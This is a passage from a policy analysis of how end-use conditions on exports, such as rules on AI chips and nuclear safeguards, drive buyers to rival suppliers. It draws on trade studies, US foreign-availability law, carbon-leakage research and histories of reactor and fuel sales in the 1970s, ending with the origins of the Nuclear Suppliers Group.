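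The displacement rate can be high even when a condition is very successful. If 49 out of 50 buyers comply and the other goes to a rival, the rate is 100 per cent, because it excludes buyers who comply.

Trade records can mislead anyone measuring the rate at which buyers change suppliers. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) gives an example from oil under sanctions. Roughly 90 per cent of Iran's crude exports reach China through transfers between ships and relabelling as Malaysian crude. China's recorded imports from Malaysia rose from about 0.2 to 1.1 million barrels a day between 2019 and 2023, more than Malaysia produces. The customs figures seem to show Malaysia replacing Iran as a supplier, but much of the oil is still Iranian, relabelled to evade sanctions.

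### What raises or lowers it

The quality gap matters most for specialised goods. Crude oil varies little between suppliers, so a buyer can replace it easily. *Economic Power in International Trade* assumes that buyers recover the smallest share of lost trade when the product is a differentiated input, and cites disruptions to neon and palladium supplies as well as export controls. AI chips are presumably closer to differentiated inputs than to oil.

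A rival supplier can take over only as many orders as it can fill, however good its product is. For Chinese buyers of AI chips, the number of orders they can move to a rival depends largely on how many chips Huawei can make.

Switching costs reduce the value of the rival's offer just as a higher price would. If they exceed 20 in the example, the buyer with the forbidden use would lose money by buying from the rival, so it buys no compute.

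The number of suppliers with the same terms can matter even more. If the rival adopts the condition too, its chip loses the half of its value that came from the forbidden use. The buyer would then get 30 − 40 − 10 = −20, before any cost of complying, and again buys nothing. But a single supplier that doesn't adopt the condition can undo this if it has the capacity. In *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a debate published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the defender of export controls concedes that they reduce US companies' sales, and argues that effective controls have to block non-US sources as well. On this view, the main danger is that foreign competitors undercut the controls. Nuclear suppliers eventually dealt with the same danger by agreeing on common terms.

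*Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026), which models closed shipping routes, explains that buyers usually replace more of their lost supply over time, as they find other suppliers, test their products and sign contracts. Studies find little replacement within months and much more over years. For a one-year closure, the paper tests values between 10 and 50 per cent for the share that buyers cannot replace, and states that the evidence does not establish a single value. It adds that a buyer will wait out a short interruption but has no reason to wait if it expects a long one. A neocloud that thinks a court will soon strike down the US rule of November 2026 may therefore put off switching, whereas one that expects the rule to last will start looking for other suppliers at once.

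### Which buyers leave

In the example, the condition leaves the honest buyer worse off by 5 and the buyer with the forbidden use worse off by 55, so it mainly drives away the buyers it targets. Economists call this sorting. The people who wrote the condition welcome it because the lost sales are the ones they wanted to prevent.

Sorting gets worse when honest buyers have different compliance costs. Suppose that 20 of 100 buyers have the forbidden use and the other 80 are honest buyers whose compliance costs are spread evenly between 0 and 40. Assume the rival can serve everyone and the checks are good enough to deter cheating.

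| Value of the rival's chip | Honest buyers leave if complying costs more than | Honest buyers who leave | Targeted buyers who leave | Targeted buyers as a share of those leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 80 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 25% |

As the rival supplier improves, the condition has no further effect on the targeted buyers, who had already left, but it drives away three times as many honest buyers. Their orders also give the rival money to expand.

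Some honest buyers find a condition hard to accept because they need secrecy. A cloud company may have promised its tenants confidentiality, or a tenant may not want a foreign government to know the size of its projects. For others, such as a Malaysian neocloud whose supplier has to wait for a licence, the problem is delay.

An honest buyer may also fear that the supplier's government will cut it off for reasons unrelated to its conduct. South Korean chipmakers had reason to consider this risk in July 2019, when Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control organisation, linked the measure to worries about end use. Among other things, it cited hydrogen fluoride that should have gone back to Japan as defective but did not appear in Japan's import statistics. Kim (2024), by contrast, describes the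 measure as a response to a South Korean court ruling on forced labour in the 1940s. If Kim is right, a chipmaker could not have protected its supply by keeping better records.

Haggard and Kim report that South Korea's National Assembly passed a supplementary budget on 2 August 2019 to support substitutes for Japanese products. Japan's licence requirement covered hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, but Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, found a large fall in Japanese exports to South Korea only for hydrogen fluoride.

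The quality gap may explain part of the difference. According to Taipei Times (2019), the South Korean company Soulbrain already supplied hydrogen fluoride to Samsung and was building a plant to match the purity of the Japanese product. The leading Japanese photoresist maker said a new photoresist takes up to two years to develop.

### Foreign availability and carbon leakage

US export law includes a test, called foreign availability, of whether foreign supply of a good would defeat controls on exporting it. The idea dates from the early Cold War, when, according to International Business-Government Counsellors, the United States recognised that its controls would not protect it if other countries sold the same goods freely. Congress wrote an early version of the test into law in 1977.

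The current version is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, which covers only goods controlled for national security reasons. Foreign availability exists if a country can in fact get a product of comparable quality from a source outside the United States in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective.

These criteria closely match the model. "Comparable quality" corresponds to the quality gap and covers function, performance and service life. "Sufficient quantity" corresponds to the rival's capacity. The regulation also accounts for suppliers with common terms, because for most destinations a product does not ordinarily count as available if the other country sells it only under a comparable licence and coordinates its controls with the United States. The criteria do not include price or switching costs.

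An exporter whose licence application is denied can submit evidence of foreign availability, such as catalogues, photographs and eyewitness statements. Once BIS opens an assessment, the Commerce Secretary has four months to decide. If foreign availability exists, the Secretary lifts the control or approves the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse it or the President overrides the finding on national security grounds. After an override, the President must negotiate with the governments of the other suppliers to end the availability, which in the model's terms means persuading the rival to adopt the condition.

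The legal test is pass or fail, so it does not measure the degree of displacement. For China and the other "controlled countries" listed in the regulation, a quantity is sufficient if it meets the country's military needs. A rival that can fill 30 per cent of all orders might therefore pass the test if the armed forces need less than that, even though it could not supply most commercial buyers.

The test has been controversial for decades. The Congressional Research Service (2002) described industry groups that wanted foreign availability to limit controls on widely sold technology, and opponents who thought this would severely weaken the controls. The result of the test depends heavily on how strictly "comparable" is interpreted. With the slower chip in the example, the exporter would lose every targeted sale and consider the control a failure, but a defence official might be satisfied because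 the buyers would still get 40 per cent less performance than they wanted.

Environmental economists use a similar measure, called the leakage rate. If one country makes pollution expensive, some production may move abroad, and the leakage rate is the resulting rise in emissions elsewhere as a share of the cut at home. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimated this rate for pairs of countries and manufacturing sectors. The median was about 3 per cent and the average 14 per cent, because a minority of cases, such as basic metals, leak far more than the rest. This spread suggests that displacement in one industry is weak evidence about another, so neither number is a good guide to chips.

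*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (2026), a review of many studies, finds that modelled leakage is typically lower when a scheme covers more of the world's emissions, which fits the argument for common terms among suppliers. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* notes that models made before a policy takes effect usually predict more leakage than later studies find. This is a reason for some suspicion of predictions that a new condition will send every buyer to a rival supplier, although nobody has shown that the same bias applies to compute.

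The comparison with carbon leakage is limited because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from and whoever emits it, so leakage needs no weighting for quality. With compute, it matters who the buyer is, so a condition with a displacement rate of 14 per cent could fail completely if the displaced buyers included the one military laboratory it was meant to stop.

### Did buyers cut off by US controls find other suppliers?

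In *Securing Technological Leadership*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied Chinese organisations that BIS had put on its restricted lists. They collected the listings by hand, matched them with FactSet Revere, a commercial database of supplier relationships, and identified 92 listed organisations with 358 US suppliers.

To estimate the effect of a listing, they compared how listed companies changed with how Chinese companies that BIS had never listed, or had not yet listed, changed from three years before each round of listings to three years after. They kept the rounds separate so that companies listed early did not distort the comparison for those listed later. The percentages below are calculated from their coefficients, with a range where two versions of the estimate differ.

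| Outcome for listed Chinese companies | Change relative to other companies |
|---|---|
| Relationships with US suppliers that ended | +70 to 76% |
| New Chinese suppliers | +49 to 60% |
| New US suppliers | −19 to 23%, not statistically significant |
| Total number of suppliers | 0 to +7%, not statistically significant |
| Chinese share of suppliers | +34 to 35% |
| US share of suppliers | −25 to 28% |

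On a simple count, the listed companies replaced the suppliers they lost, mostly with Chinese ones, which suggests displacement close to 100 per cent. Displacement weighted by capability could be far lower, because the database counts a Chinese supplier of an inferior part the same as the American company it replaced. The estimate for total suppliers is also imprecise, because the listed companies contribute only 211 yearly observations. The second version, which puts the change at zero, is compatible with anything from a loss of 19 per cent to a gain of 24 per cent.

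Crosignani and colleagues also examined foreign companies that already supplied the listed buyers. Revenue at the suppliers in US-allied countries rose by 14 to 17 per cent relative to similar firms, with no significant change in profits. This is total revenue, so the extra sales may not have gone to the listed buyers. The best-known example is ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print circuits onto chips. Chinese companies bought more of its machines for several years before the Netherlands, under US pressure, restricted their export.

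Being on one of these lists usually restricts a buyer more than an end-use condition does. In most cases, BIS presumes it will refuse a licence for a company on the Entity List, so the company can't regain access by making promises. The Unverified List, which is also in the sample, is closer to a condition, because BIS uses it for companies whose end use it could not confirm and removes them after a successful check. But Crosignani and colleagues do not report separately how buyers on that list responded.

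A better match is a 2007 US rule that required a licence for certain dual-use goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. BIS's draft covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 of them after public comments. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this change to compare Chinese firms that had imported goods in the 59 controlled categories, such as machine tools and jet-engine parts, with firms that had imported goods only in the 18 dropped categories. It follows both groups from 2000 to 2013.

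Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to the comparison group, and imports from the world as a whole fell by 55.4 per cent. Other foreign suppliers did not replace the lost US imports. The value of imports from outside the United States did not change significantly, and the share of firms buying from those suppliers fell by about four percentage points.

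BIS chose the products partly because other countries did not readily supply them, so the study's sample is in effect weighted toward goods with a wide quality gap or little rival capacity. A rule on more ordinary goods might have produced more switching. Import records also leave out purchases from Chinese makers, and Crosignani and colleagues found that most of the new suppliers were Chinese. The two studies are compatible if buyers turned to domestic suppliers.

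There are signs that the affected firms switched suppliers or tried to do without the controlled products. Their research spending rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. When Liu and colleagues match firms more closely, the result for research spending disappears but the one for patents holds up. Among Chinese companies that made the controlled products and sold to these firms, patent applications in the restricted technologies more than quadrupled, from a very low base of about 0.02 a year per company. Sales at the affected firms fell by only about 3 per cent, and the statistical evidence for that fall is weak. Either the firms found tolerable substitutes or the controlled goods were a small part of what they needed.

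The fall of 89.5 per cent is surprisingly large for a rule aimed only at military use. Liu and colleagues suggest that US exporters, especially smaller ones, found it hard to work out how a Chinese company was connected to the armed forces, so many avoided any deal that carried legal risk. BIS had created a programme to approve trustworthy civilian buyers in advance, but most Chinese firms could not meet its requirements. It is also possible, though less likely, that most of the buyers had military ties.

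Crosignani and colleagues found the same caution among US suppliers whose customers BIS had listed. Those suppliers ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, compared with similar firms. They also formed about 40 per cent fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. (The paper's text puts this fall at 60 to 68 per cent, but that appears to come from dropping a minus sign in the calculation.)

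The model assumes that an honest buyer can always get the better chip by complying, so it leaves out the possibility that sellers refuse whole groups of customers. If they do, an honest buyer with a compliance cost of 5 loses the option worth 35 and takes the rival's chip, worth 10. The chip sellers who told neoclouds in November 2026 to drop their Chinese customers put some buyers in that position.

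## Reactor buyers who could choose between safeguards terms

In the 1970s, a country that wanted a nuclear power station could seek offers from several governments, which attached different conditions to much the same product. The US government later tried to find out which sales it had lost because of its terms, so there is unusually good evidence on why buyers chose the suppliers they did.

### What the sellers asked for

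*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1986), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, explains why exporters worry about civilian reactors. Most commercial reactors need enriched uranium, which has a higher concentration of the material that sustains a chain reaction. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Used fuel contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract for bombs. The United States and other advanced nuclear countries had assumed that anyone who wanted a bomb would build separate plants for it. But in 1974, India exploded a nuclear device with material from a civilian reactor, which it had built and run partly with indirect help from the United States and other exporters.

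The most common condition was inspection. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. These are inspections and accounting, usually by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. McManus and Marshall (1980) also report, in *United States Nuclear Export Controls*, that 21 supplier countries had agreed to make buyers promise not to make explosives or pass the goods on. These terms covered only what the seller had supplied, so a buyer outside the treaty could run another plant without inspections.

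A buyer also needed American consent before it reprocessed used fuel of US origin or sent it abroad for reprocessing. US policy severely restricted exports of enrichment technology, so a buyer could rarely get it by making promises.

Some sellers asked for full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear activities, not only the item supplied. In 1977 Canada, whose technology India had used for its 1974 nuclear explosion, began withholding uranium from countries that were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or had no full-scope safeguards, according to GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981).

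The burden of these terms depended on the buyer's plans. Japan, South Korea and Spain hoped that reprocessing and plutonium-fuelled reactors would make them less dependent on imported energy. The consent rule let a foreign government hold up this part of their energy policy, even if they had no interest in weapons. Brazil and India objected more to unequal treatment, since other countries already had the technology or did not face the same inspections.

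### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act became law on 10 March 1978. It promised adequate fuel to countries that followed effective non-proliferation policies. In return, a country without nuclear weapons had to have safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities before it could receive major exports such as reactors and fuel. The requirement took effect 18 to 24 months after the Act became law.

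The American version of full-scope safeguards was weaker than the treaty's. Officials only had to establish that safeguards applied to every plant the buyer had at the time of the export. The buyer did not have to promise the same for plants it built later.

The Act also required the president to renegotiate existing cooperation agreements to match the new terms. Many buyers saw this as a unilateral change to a binding contract. Another provision required the president to consider every year whether to add further conditions. GAO wanted Congress to repeal that provision because it could add to fears that the terms might tighten at any time.

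An application for a US licence to export a reactor or its fuel went first to five departments and agencies, which all had to agree, and then to the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If the commission did not approve, the president could overrule it, and Congress could overrule the president. About 85 per cent of licences were for minor items, and officials issued these on time. They missed the deadline for the vast majority of major exports, although the delays were getting shorter. The delays often arose because the buyer did not meet US conditions or an agency was unsure whether it did. A buyer therefore had to allow for an unpredictable wait as well as the inspections.

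### Why American companies sold fewer reactors

American companies won 86 per cent of reactor exports to non-communist countries in 1970–1973 but less than 50 per cent in 1974–1979, according to GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980). The yearly figures in its 1981 report give these totals, with capacity in megawatts (MW):

| Period | Reactors sold by US firms | Reactors sold by foreign firms | Total capacity sold per year | US share of capacity |
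|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1973 | 24 | 5 | 6,236 MW | 86% |
| 1974–1977 | 16 | 18 | 8,600 MW | 45% |
| 1978–1980 | 4 | 8 | 3,258 MW | 39% |

Most of the fall in the US share came too early for the Act to explain it. The share was 100 per cent in 1972, 60 per cent in 1973 and 49 per cent in 1974, so it had dropped sharply before India's test. European manufacturers had learned to build reactors, some of them under licences that paid royalties to American companies. They took over their home markets and then competed with the American companies abroad.

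A slump in the reactor market explains much of the later fall in American companies' sales, from about 5,360 MW a year in 1970–1973 to 1,260 MW a year in 1978–1980. If the companies had kept their 86 per cent share as the market shrank, they would have sold about 2,800 MW a year. On this rough calculation, the slump accounts for about three-fifths of the fall and the lower market share for two-fifths. Safeguards terms can explain only part of the lower share.

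In 1980, GAO found "little evidence" that the Act had caused lost sales, but it could not measure the effect. Foreign buyers rarely distinguished the Act from the president's own policies. They ordered only 12 reactors between the Act's passage and 1981, and US rules on human rights, bribery and environmental reviews may also have deterred some of them.

The US Commerce Department objected that the more reasons a buyer has to go elsewhere, the harder it is to attribute a lost sale to any one of them, even though each makes the loss more likely. The objection is fair. With so few orders, a moderate effect would have been almost impossible to detect, so the finding doesn't show that the Act had no effect.

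Some orders went abroad for reasons that had little to do with safeguards. Spanish utilities bought German reactors in 1975 and 1977 because West Germany offered better financing. South Africa first chose General Electric, but the company had to withdraw when its partnership with a European firm broke up. South Africa then bought from France in 1976.

South Korea ordered four reactors from the American company Westinghouse after the Act passed, but it worried about US policy and insisted on a right to cancel if the export licences did not arrive in time. US financing may have helped keep it as a customer. Multinational Monitor (1980), a magazine critical of large corporations, reported that South Korea had received $2.4 billion of the $4.3 billion that the US Export-Import Bank had allocated for reactor exports to developing countries. When South Korea bought two French reactors in November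 1980, Westinghouse and the State Department thought US safeguards policy had contributed somewhat, but the order mainly fulfilled commitments from the mid-1970s.

### Brazil's agreement with West Germany

GAO found that American policy before the Act had played a part in losing orders from Brazil and Iran. In Brazil's case, much of the problem was fuel supply. The United States dominated the supply of enriched uranium, but in 1974 it ran short of capacity, stopped signing long-term contracts, and announced that future contracts would depend on available capacity. Brazil could not be sure of American fuel for a new reactor, and US restrictions on enrichment technology prevented it from buying an American enrichment plant to make its own.

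West Germany offered Brazil a larger package. In 1975, Brazil agreed to buy at least two power stations, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. West Germany was also willing to let Brazil help build them. Gall (1976) described a deal for two to eight reactors, worth $2 billion to $8 billion. GAO's *Overview of Nuclear Export Policies of Major Foreign Supplier Nations* (1977) put the potential value at $4 billion.

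According to GAO, the decisive reasons for Brazil's choice of supplier were its doubts about American fuel supply, its interest in building a nuclear industry and its wish for energy independence. GAO does not include price or finance among them. Brazil had some access to American credit, since Multinational Monitor lists $220 million of Export-Import Bank support for reactor exports to the country.

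The doubts about fuel arose from a shortage of capacity, not from a safeguards condition. The American refusal to sell enrichment technology did push Brazil towards West Germany, but Brazil could not have overcome that refusal by accepting more inspections. The purchase is therefore weak evidence that buyers leave to avoid inspectors, and better evidence that a rival supplier can win an order by including something the first supplier won't sell.

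Gall argued that Washington should have paid closer attention to the terms on which countries such as France and West Germany could re-export American nuclear technology. By the time of the Brazilian agreement, the United States could only protest. In June 1977, West Germany announced that it would stop exporting technology that buyers could use to make atomic weapons, but it reaffirmed its contract with Brazil.

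Angra 2, one of the German-designed power stations, began producing electricity in 2000. Dunlap writes in a doctoral dissertation on the nuclear programmes of Brazil and Argentina that both countries kept working on enrichment and reprocessing while their governments began to cooperate on peaceful uses. By 1995, both had ended early-stage weapons programmes and accepted full safeguards. Brazil had therefore explored a weapon to some extent, but this does not show that the German technology brought it closer to one.

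### Iran's orders from France and West Germany

A condition affected Iran's choice of supplier more directly. American companies could not obtain orders from Iran until the two governments completed a cooperation agreement. The United States wanted a veto over any transfer of used fuel for reprocessing, and Iran opposed it. Between 1975 and 1977, Iran ordered six reactors from West Germany and France, including two covered by a 1976 letter of intent to France.

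The dispute kept American companies from competing, so Iran's choice is not evidence of how it would have weighed an American price or loan against the veto. The reactors differed little, since France and West Germany both sold the light-water type that American companies made. France's main manufacturer had learned to build it under licence from an American company.

Iran was also a partner in Eurodif, a joint venture that was building an enrichment plant in France and gave its foreign owners a share of the output. A more secure fuel supply may therefore have attracted Iran to France, in addition to freedom from the American veto. The fuel supply would not explain Iran's orders from West Germany.

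Iran is still the clearest example here of a buyer that refused a condition and bought comparable reactors elsewhere. The United States lost the orders without getting the veto. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, from the US non-proliferation research group NPEC, describes the history of such American efforts as mixed, citing a study of attempts to persuade Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan.

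Switching suppliers brought Iran little for decades. After the 1979 revolution, the new government intended to end the nuclear programme, and in 1981 GAO thought the German and French reactors would probably never be finished. Russia eventually completed one of the German units, at Bushehr, which began supplying electricity in 2011. An unfinished reactor produces no plutonium, so until then the orders added little to Iran's weapons options.

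### Argentina's choice between Canada and West Germany

Argentina had reduced its dependence on foreign fuel before it compared offers for its next reactor. It preferred heavy-water reactors that run on natural uranium, which does not need enrichment. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it chose this type so that it could develop the whole fuel cycle at home, use less uranium per unit of electricity and give more of the work to domestic industry. The US Commerce Department thought Argentina also wanted to avoid trouble obtaining enriched fuel. American companies did not make heavy-water reactors, so they could not win the order whatever their safeguards terms. Canada and West Germany did, and both had sold reactors to Argentina before.

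In September 1977, President Carter told Argentina's president that he envisaged common policies on exports of nuclear technology, heavy water and enriched uranium (White House, 1977). In July 1979, the Toronto Star reported that Canada had renewed a pledge to sell Argentina a reactor and a heavy-water plant "without additional clauses or safeguards", according to a note to the *Memorandum from the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (Brzezinski, 1979).

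Argentina chose West Germany for the reactor. Its atomic energy commission signed a letter of intent with the German manufacturer Kraftwerk Union in October 1979, according to Fischer, Golan and Pieroni (1982) in *Building a 745 MWe pressure-vessel PHWR in the Argentine*. The two sides signed the main contracts in May 1980, and Argentina's government approved them in July 1981. Argentina also decided to buy a heavy-water production plant from Switzerland.

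The best evidence that Canada's conditions mattered is the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Australia*, which records talks between American and Swiss officials. Gerard Smith, the US envoy, told the Swiss that Argentina was willing to pay half a billion dollars more for West German reactors to avoid the full-scope safeguards that Canada required for the same transaction.

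His statement fits the stricter uranium policy Canada had followed since 1977, but it seems to conflict with the newspaper report. Perhaps "additional" meant beyond what Canada already required, or perhaps the Canadian offer changed after July. Smith also had a reason to stress the point, because he was urging the Swiss not to let Argentina develop nuclear facilities without safeguards. Canada probably asked for full-scope safeguards, but Argentina's motive for refusing the offer is less certain.

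GAO estimated that the German reactor was worth $1.6 billion. If Smith's figure refers to the same equipment, the Canadian offer would have been about $1.1 billion, and Argentina paid about 45 per cent more to buy from West Germany.

Argentina had reasons to pay that premium besides avoiding inspections. A Swiss official, von Arx, replied to Smith that Argentina had suffered a huge cost overrun on an earlier Canadian reactor. If Argentina expected a new Canadian reactor to cost $300 million more than the quoted price, the premium for buying from West Germany would be only $200 million. An expected overrun of $500 million would eliminate it. The German contracts also provided for a new engineering company in Argentina and for cooperation on fuel technology, which a country seeking nuclear self-sufficiency would value.

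The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Argentina to the Department of State* reports an Argentine view that Washington had also pushed West Germany and Switzerland to demand full-scope safeguards, which went beyond what the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, had agreed to require. Smith assured the Swiss that the United States did not want an embargo on their heavy-water technology.

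The United States had some influence over Switzerland because the Swiss wanted nuclear fuel. A March 1980 letter in the Swiss diplomatic archive (Dodis, *USA, Nukleare Transportbewilligungen und schweiz. Exporte nach Argentinien*, 1980) warned that cooperation with Argentina would affect how Washington handled Swiss fuel requests. A supplier with easier terms may need something from a stricter supplier, which limits how freely it can set its own terms.

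Combustion Engineering, an American company, may have lost a smaller order because of the Act. It was apparently a leading contender to supply a reactor vessel and other components for the German reactor. Argentina had not agreed to full-scope safeguards, so it could not meet the Act's export conditions. While the two governments discussed a way around the problem, the contract went to a German company. American industry officials valued the contract at $60 million and 200 jobs for three years, and called it a prime example of a sale lost because of the Act. The $60 million was less than 4 per cent of the reactor's estimated value.

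The builders of Argentina's German reactor, Atucha 2, expected it to enter commercial operation in 1988, but it did so only in May 2016, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Argentina*. After a repair and a period at reduced power, it returned to its full capacity of 745 MW in January 2026, and its operating licence now runs until May 2036.

Argentina ended its early-stage weapons programme and accepted full safeguards by 1995, before Atucha 2 started. If Smith was right about its motive, Argentina had paid hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid those safeguards. The purchase kept it free to refuse inspections for some years, but the reactor produced no plutonium in that period.

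### Fuel for India's Tarapur reactors

The United States supplied enriched uranium for India's Tarapur power station under an agreement signed in 1963. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made further supply depend on full-scope safeguards. India regarded this condition as discriminatory because countries with recognised nuclear weapons did not have to accept such safeguards, and it argued that withholding the fuel would break the 1963 agreement.

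In 1980, US officials had to decide on two licence applications for Tarapur fuel. The executive branch argued that the new requirement did not apply, because the applications had arrived before September 1979 and the fuel should have left before the 10 March 1980 deadline. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission held that the requirement applied to anything shipped after the deadline, whatever the application date.

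Carter authorised the fuel exports to India on 19 June, saying that refusing them would seriously harm American non-proliferation objectives. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 against them in September. Six days later, the Senate supported Carter by 48 votes to 46, which was enough to approve the exports. Officials agreed that India would have to accept full-scope safeguards to receive more fuel, unless the president granted another waiver.

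The waiver may have weakened the American position with Pakistan. Pakistanis complained that Washington pressured them over their nuclear programme while continuing to supply India, which had exploded a nuclear device and refused full-scope safeguards. Pakistan said it would not accept such safeguards until India did.

American supply then stopped, and in 1982 France took over as Tarapur's supplier without requiring full-scope safeguards. Price, finance and reactor technology had little to do with this change. India would not have needed another supplier if the United States had kept delivering under the old terms.

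Fuel was also easier to replace than a reactor. Uranium enriched to the right level works the same whoever enriches it, so the displacement rate for Tarapur's fuel was probably close to 100 per cent, whether counted in units or in capability. GAO's *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy* (1980) had already said that American reliance on enrichment as a non-proliferation tool was outdated because foreign suppliers were emerging. GAO's 1981 report added that, if current plans succeeded, foreign plants could meet all the foreign demand then under contract to the United States by the mid-1980s.

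French fuel kept Tarapur running, but India already had a weapons option, which it had demonstrated in 1974. India's other plants remained outside full-scope safeguards, and the United States could no longer use Tarapur's need for fuel to press for inspections at those plants.

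## How nuclear suppliers came to ask for the same safeguards

France could sell India fuel for Tarapur in 1982 because the exporting countries had not agreed to require full-scope safeguards. A government that sets stricter terms than its rivals may lose the order without stopping the project, so it has a reason to relax its terms unless its rivals adopt the same ones.

An invented example shows how strong this reason can be. Two countries make comparable reactors, and an order is worth 100 to whichever wins it. The buyer prefers weaker safeguards. If the terms are equal, it picks at random, so each seller expects 50. A sale on weak terms also makes the world more dangerous, which lowers each seller's payoff by 30, whoever made the sale.

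| One seller's terms | Its result if the rival stays strict | Its result if the rival relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | −30 |
| Relaxed | 100 − 30 = 70 | 50 − 30 = 20 |

Each seller does better by relaxing its terms, whatever the other does. Both therefore relax and get 20 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had stayed strict. A promise to stay strict will hold only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 20.

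Now suppose each seller loses 60 from the danger. Undercutting a strict rival brings only 40, so a seller that trusts its rival to stay strict does the same. A seller that expects to be undercut still relaxes its terms, because it will lose the 60 anyway and might as well compete for the order. In this case the sellers lack confidence in each other, and regular meetings can supply some of it. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 plausibly led several governments to see weak terms as more harmful.

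### Sales to India, North Korea and South Korea

*Nuclear Supply Dynamics* (Choi 2012), a doctoral dissertation at Seoul National University, describes four ways competition affects suppliers' terms and compares three buyers from the 1960s and 1970s.

| Choi's name for it | What the supplier does | Effect on safeguards | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Gives way to avoid deadlock with an important buyer | Weaker | Canada and the United States selling to India |
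| Lack of vigilance | Pays little attention because the buyer matters little | Weaker | The Soviet Union supplying North Korea |
| Consensus-building | Agrees terms with rivals, so that it does not face the buyer alone | Stricter | The United States and Canada selling to South Korea |
| External constraint | Stops a rival from offering weaker terms | Stricter | The United States opposing a French sale to South Korea |

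Canada and the United States competed hard for India, which was a large market and the world's largest democracy, and both compromised on safeguards. The Soviet Union had no competitor in North Korea. The market there was trivial and Soviet political influence seemed reliable, so neither Moscow nor the other suppliers worried much about proliferation.

Competition to supply South Korea was moderate. The United States persuaded Canada to ask for stringent terms and kept France from selling South Korea reprocessing technology. Choi concludes that moderate competition produces the strictest safeguards. Suppliers in fierce competition play down the risks they know about, and a supplier without competitors may not look for risks.

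Three cases cannot establish a pattern of this shape, since some curve will fit any three points. The buyers also differed in more than the number of sellers available to them. Canada's main reactor sales to India came before the Non-Proliferation Treaty and India's nuclear explosion, whereas the French sale to South Korea collapsed in early 1976, when governments had become more worried about proliferation. Suppliers might have grown stricter over those years even if competition had not changed. American officials also pressed South Korea directly, and it depended on the United States for its defence and for reactor loans. The sale may therefore have collapsed as much because of South Korea's weak position as because of the sellers' restraint.

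Choi tested the model on the cases he had used to build it and on one new case, US nuclear cooperation with India in the 2000s. The model fits the new case, in which Washington relaxed its terms for an attractive buyer, but strategic motives would also have pushed Washington to relax them.

His point about secrecy is useful even if one doubts the model. Suppliers negotiate with buyers in private, and their rivals have no legal right to see the terms. A supplier who hears that a rival has offered weaker safeguards often can't find out whether this is true.

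### Does competition spread the bomb?

Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that competition among suppliers is a key reason why nuclear weapons spread faster in some periods than in others. Without a cartel, having more suppliers increases competition, and buyers can play suppliers off against each other. When suppliers form a cartel, fewer countries can get what they need for a weapon.

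The great powers try to organise such restraint. Gheorghe argues that they are most likely to succeed when one power dominates and least likely when there are several, because rivals find it hard to cooperate. Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, divides the market into a competitive phase from 1945 to 1974, a regulated one from 1975 to 1990 and a tightly controlled one from 1991 to 2014. China, India and Israel exploited the early competition, while Brazil and Iraq came later and met coordinated refusals. Brazil does not fit this pattern neatly, because West Germany stood by its contract to supply it with enrichment and reprocessing technology.

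In *Article Review 136*, Early (2020) describes Gheorghe's explanation as being about the international system as a whole. It should therefore explain a period better than it explains one government's decision about one sale. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) had focused instead on the strategic characteristics of individual suppliers.

The main reply to Gheorghe is *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*, which disputes the assumption that nearly all vendors mainly want market share. If they did, competition would be roughly constant. It argues that a government's motive depends on the number of great powers. During the Cold War there were two, and both sold reactors to keep allies and win over non-aligned countries. Afterward, the United States had less need to do this, while Russia found reactor sales a fairly safe way to compete for influence. Russia could also act on its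 motive more easily, because autocratic leaders can keep supporting a nuclear industry that part of the public opposes.

The two accounts differ most over the years after 1991. Gheorghe expects a single dominant power to restrain nuclear trade, while the reply predicts that the power's rivals will try harder to win sales. Both can happen at once, because Russia can sell many reactors under full safeguards while refusing to sell the plants that make bomb material. The reply itself notes that great powers have reasons to do this. A large Russian market share is therefore not evidence of weak safeguards.

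### From London to full-scope safeguards

In 1975, seven supplier governments began to meet privately in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Their meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. *Nuclear Export Controls* (Glasgow, Teplinsky and Markus, 2012) traces the group's creation to India's 1974 nuclear test.

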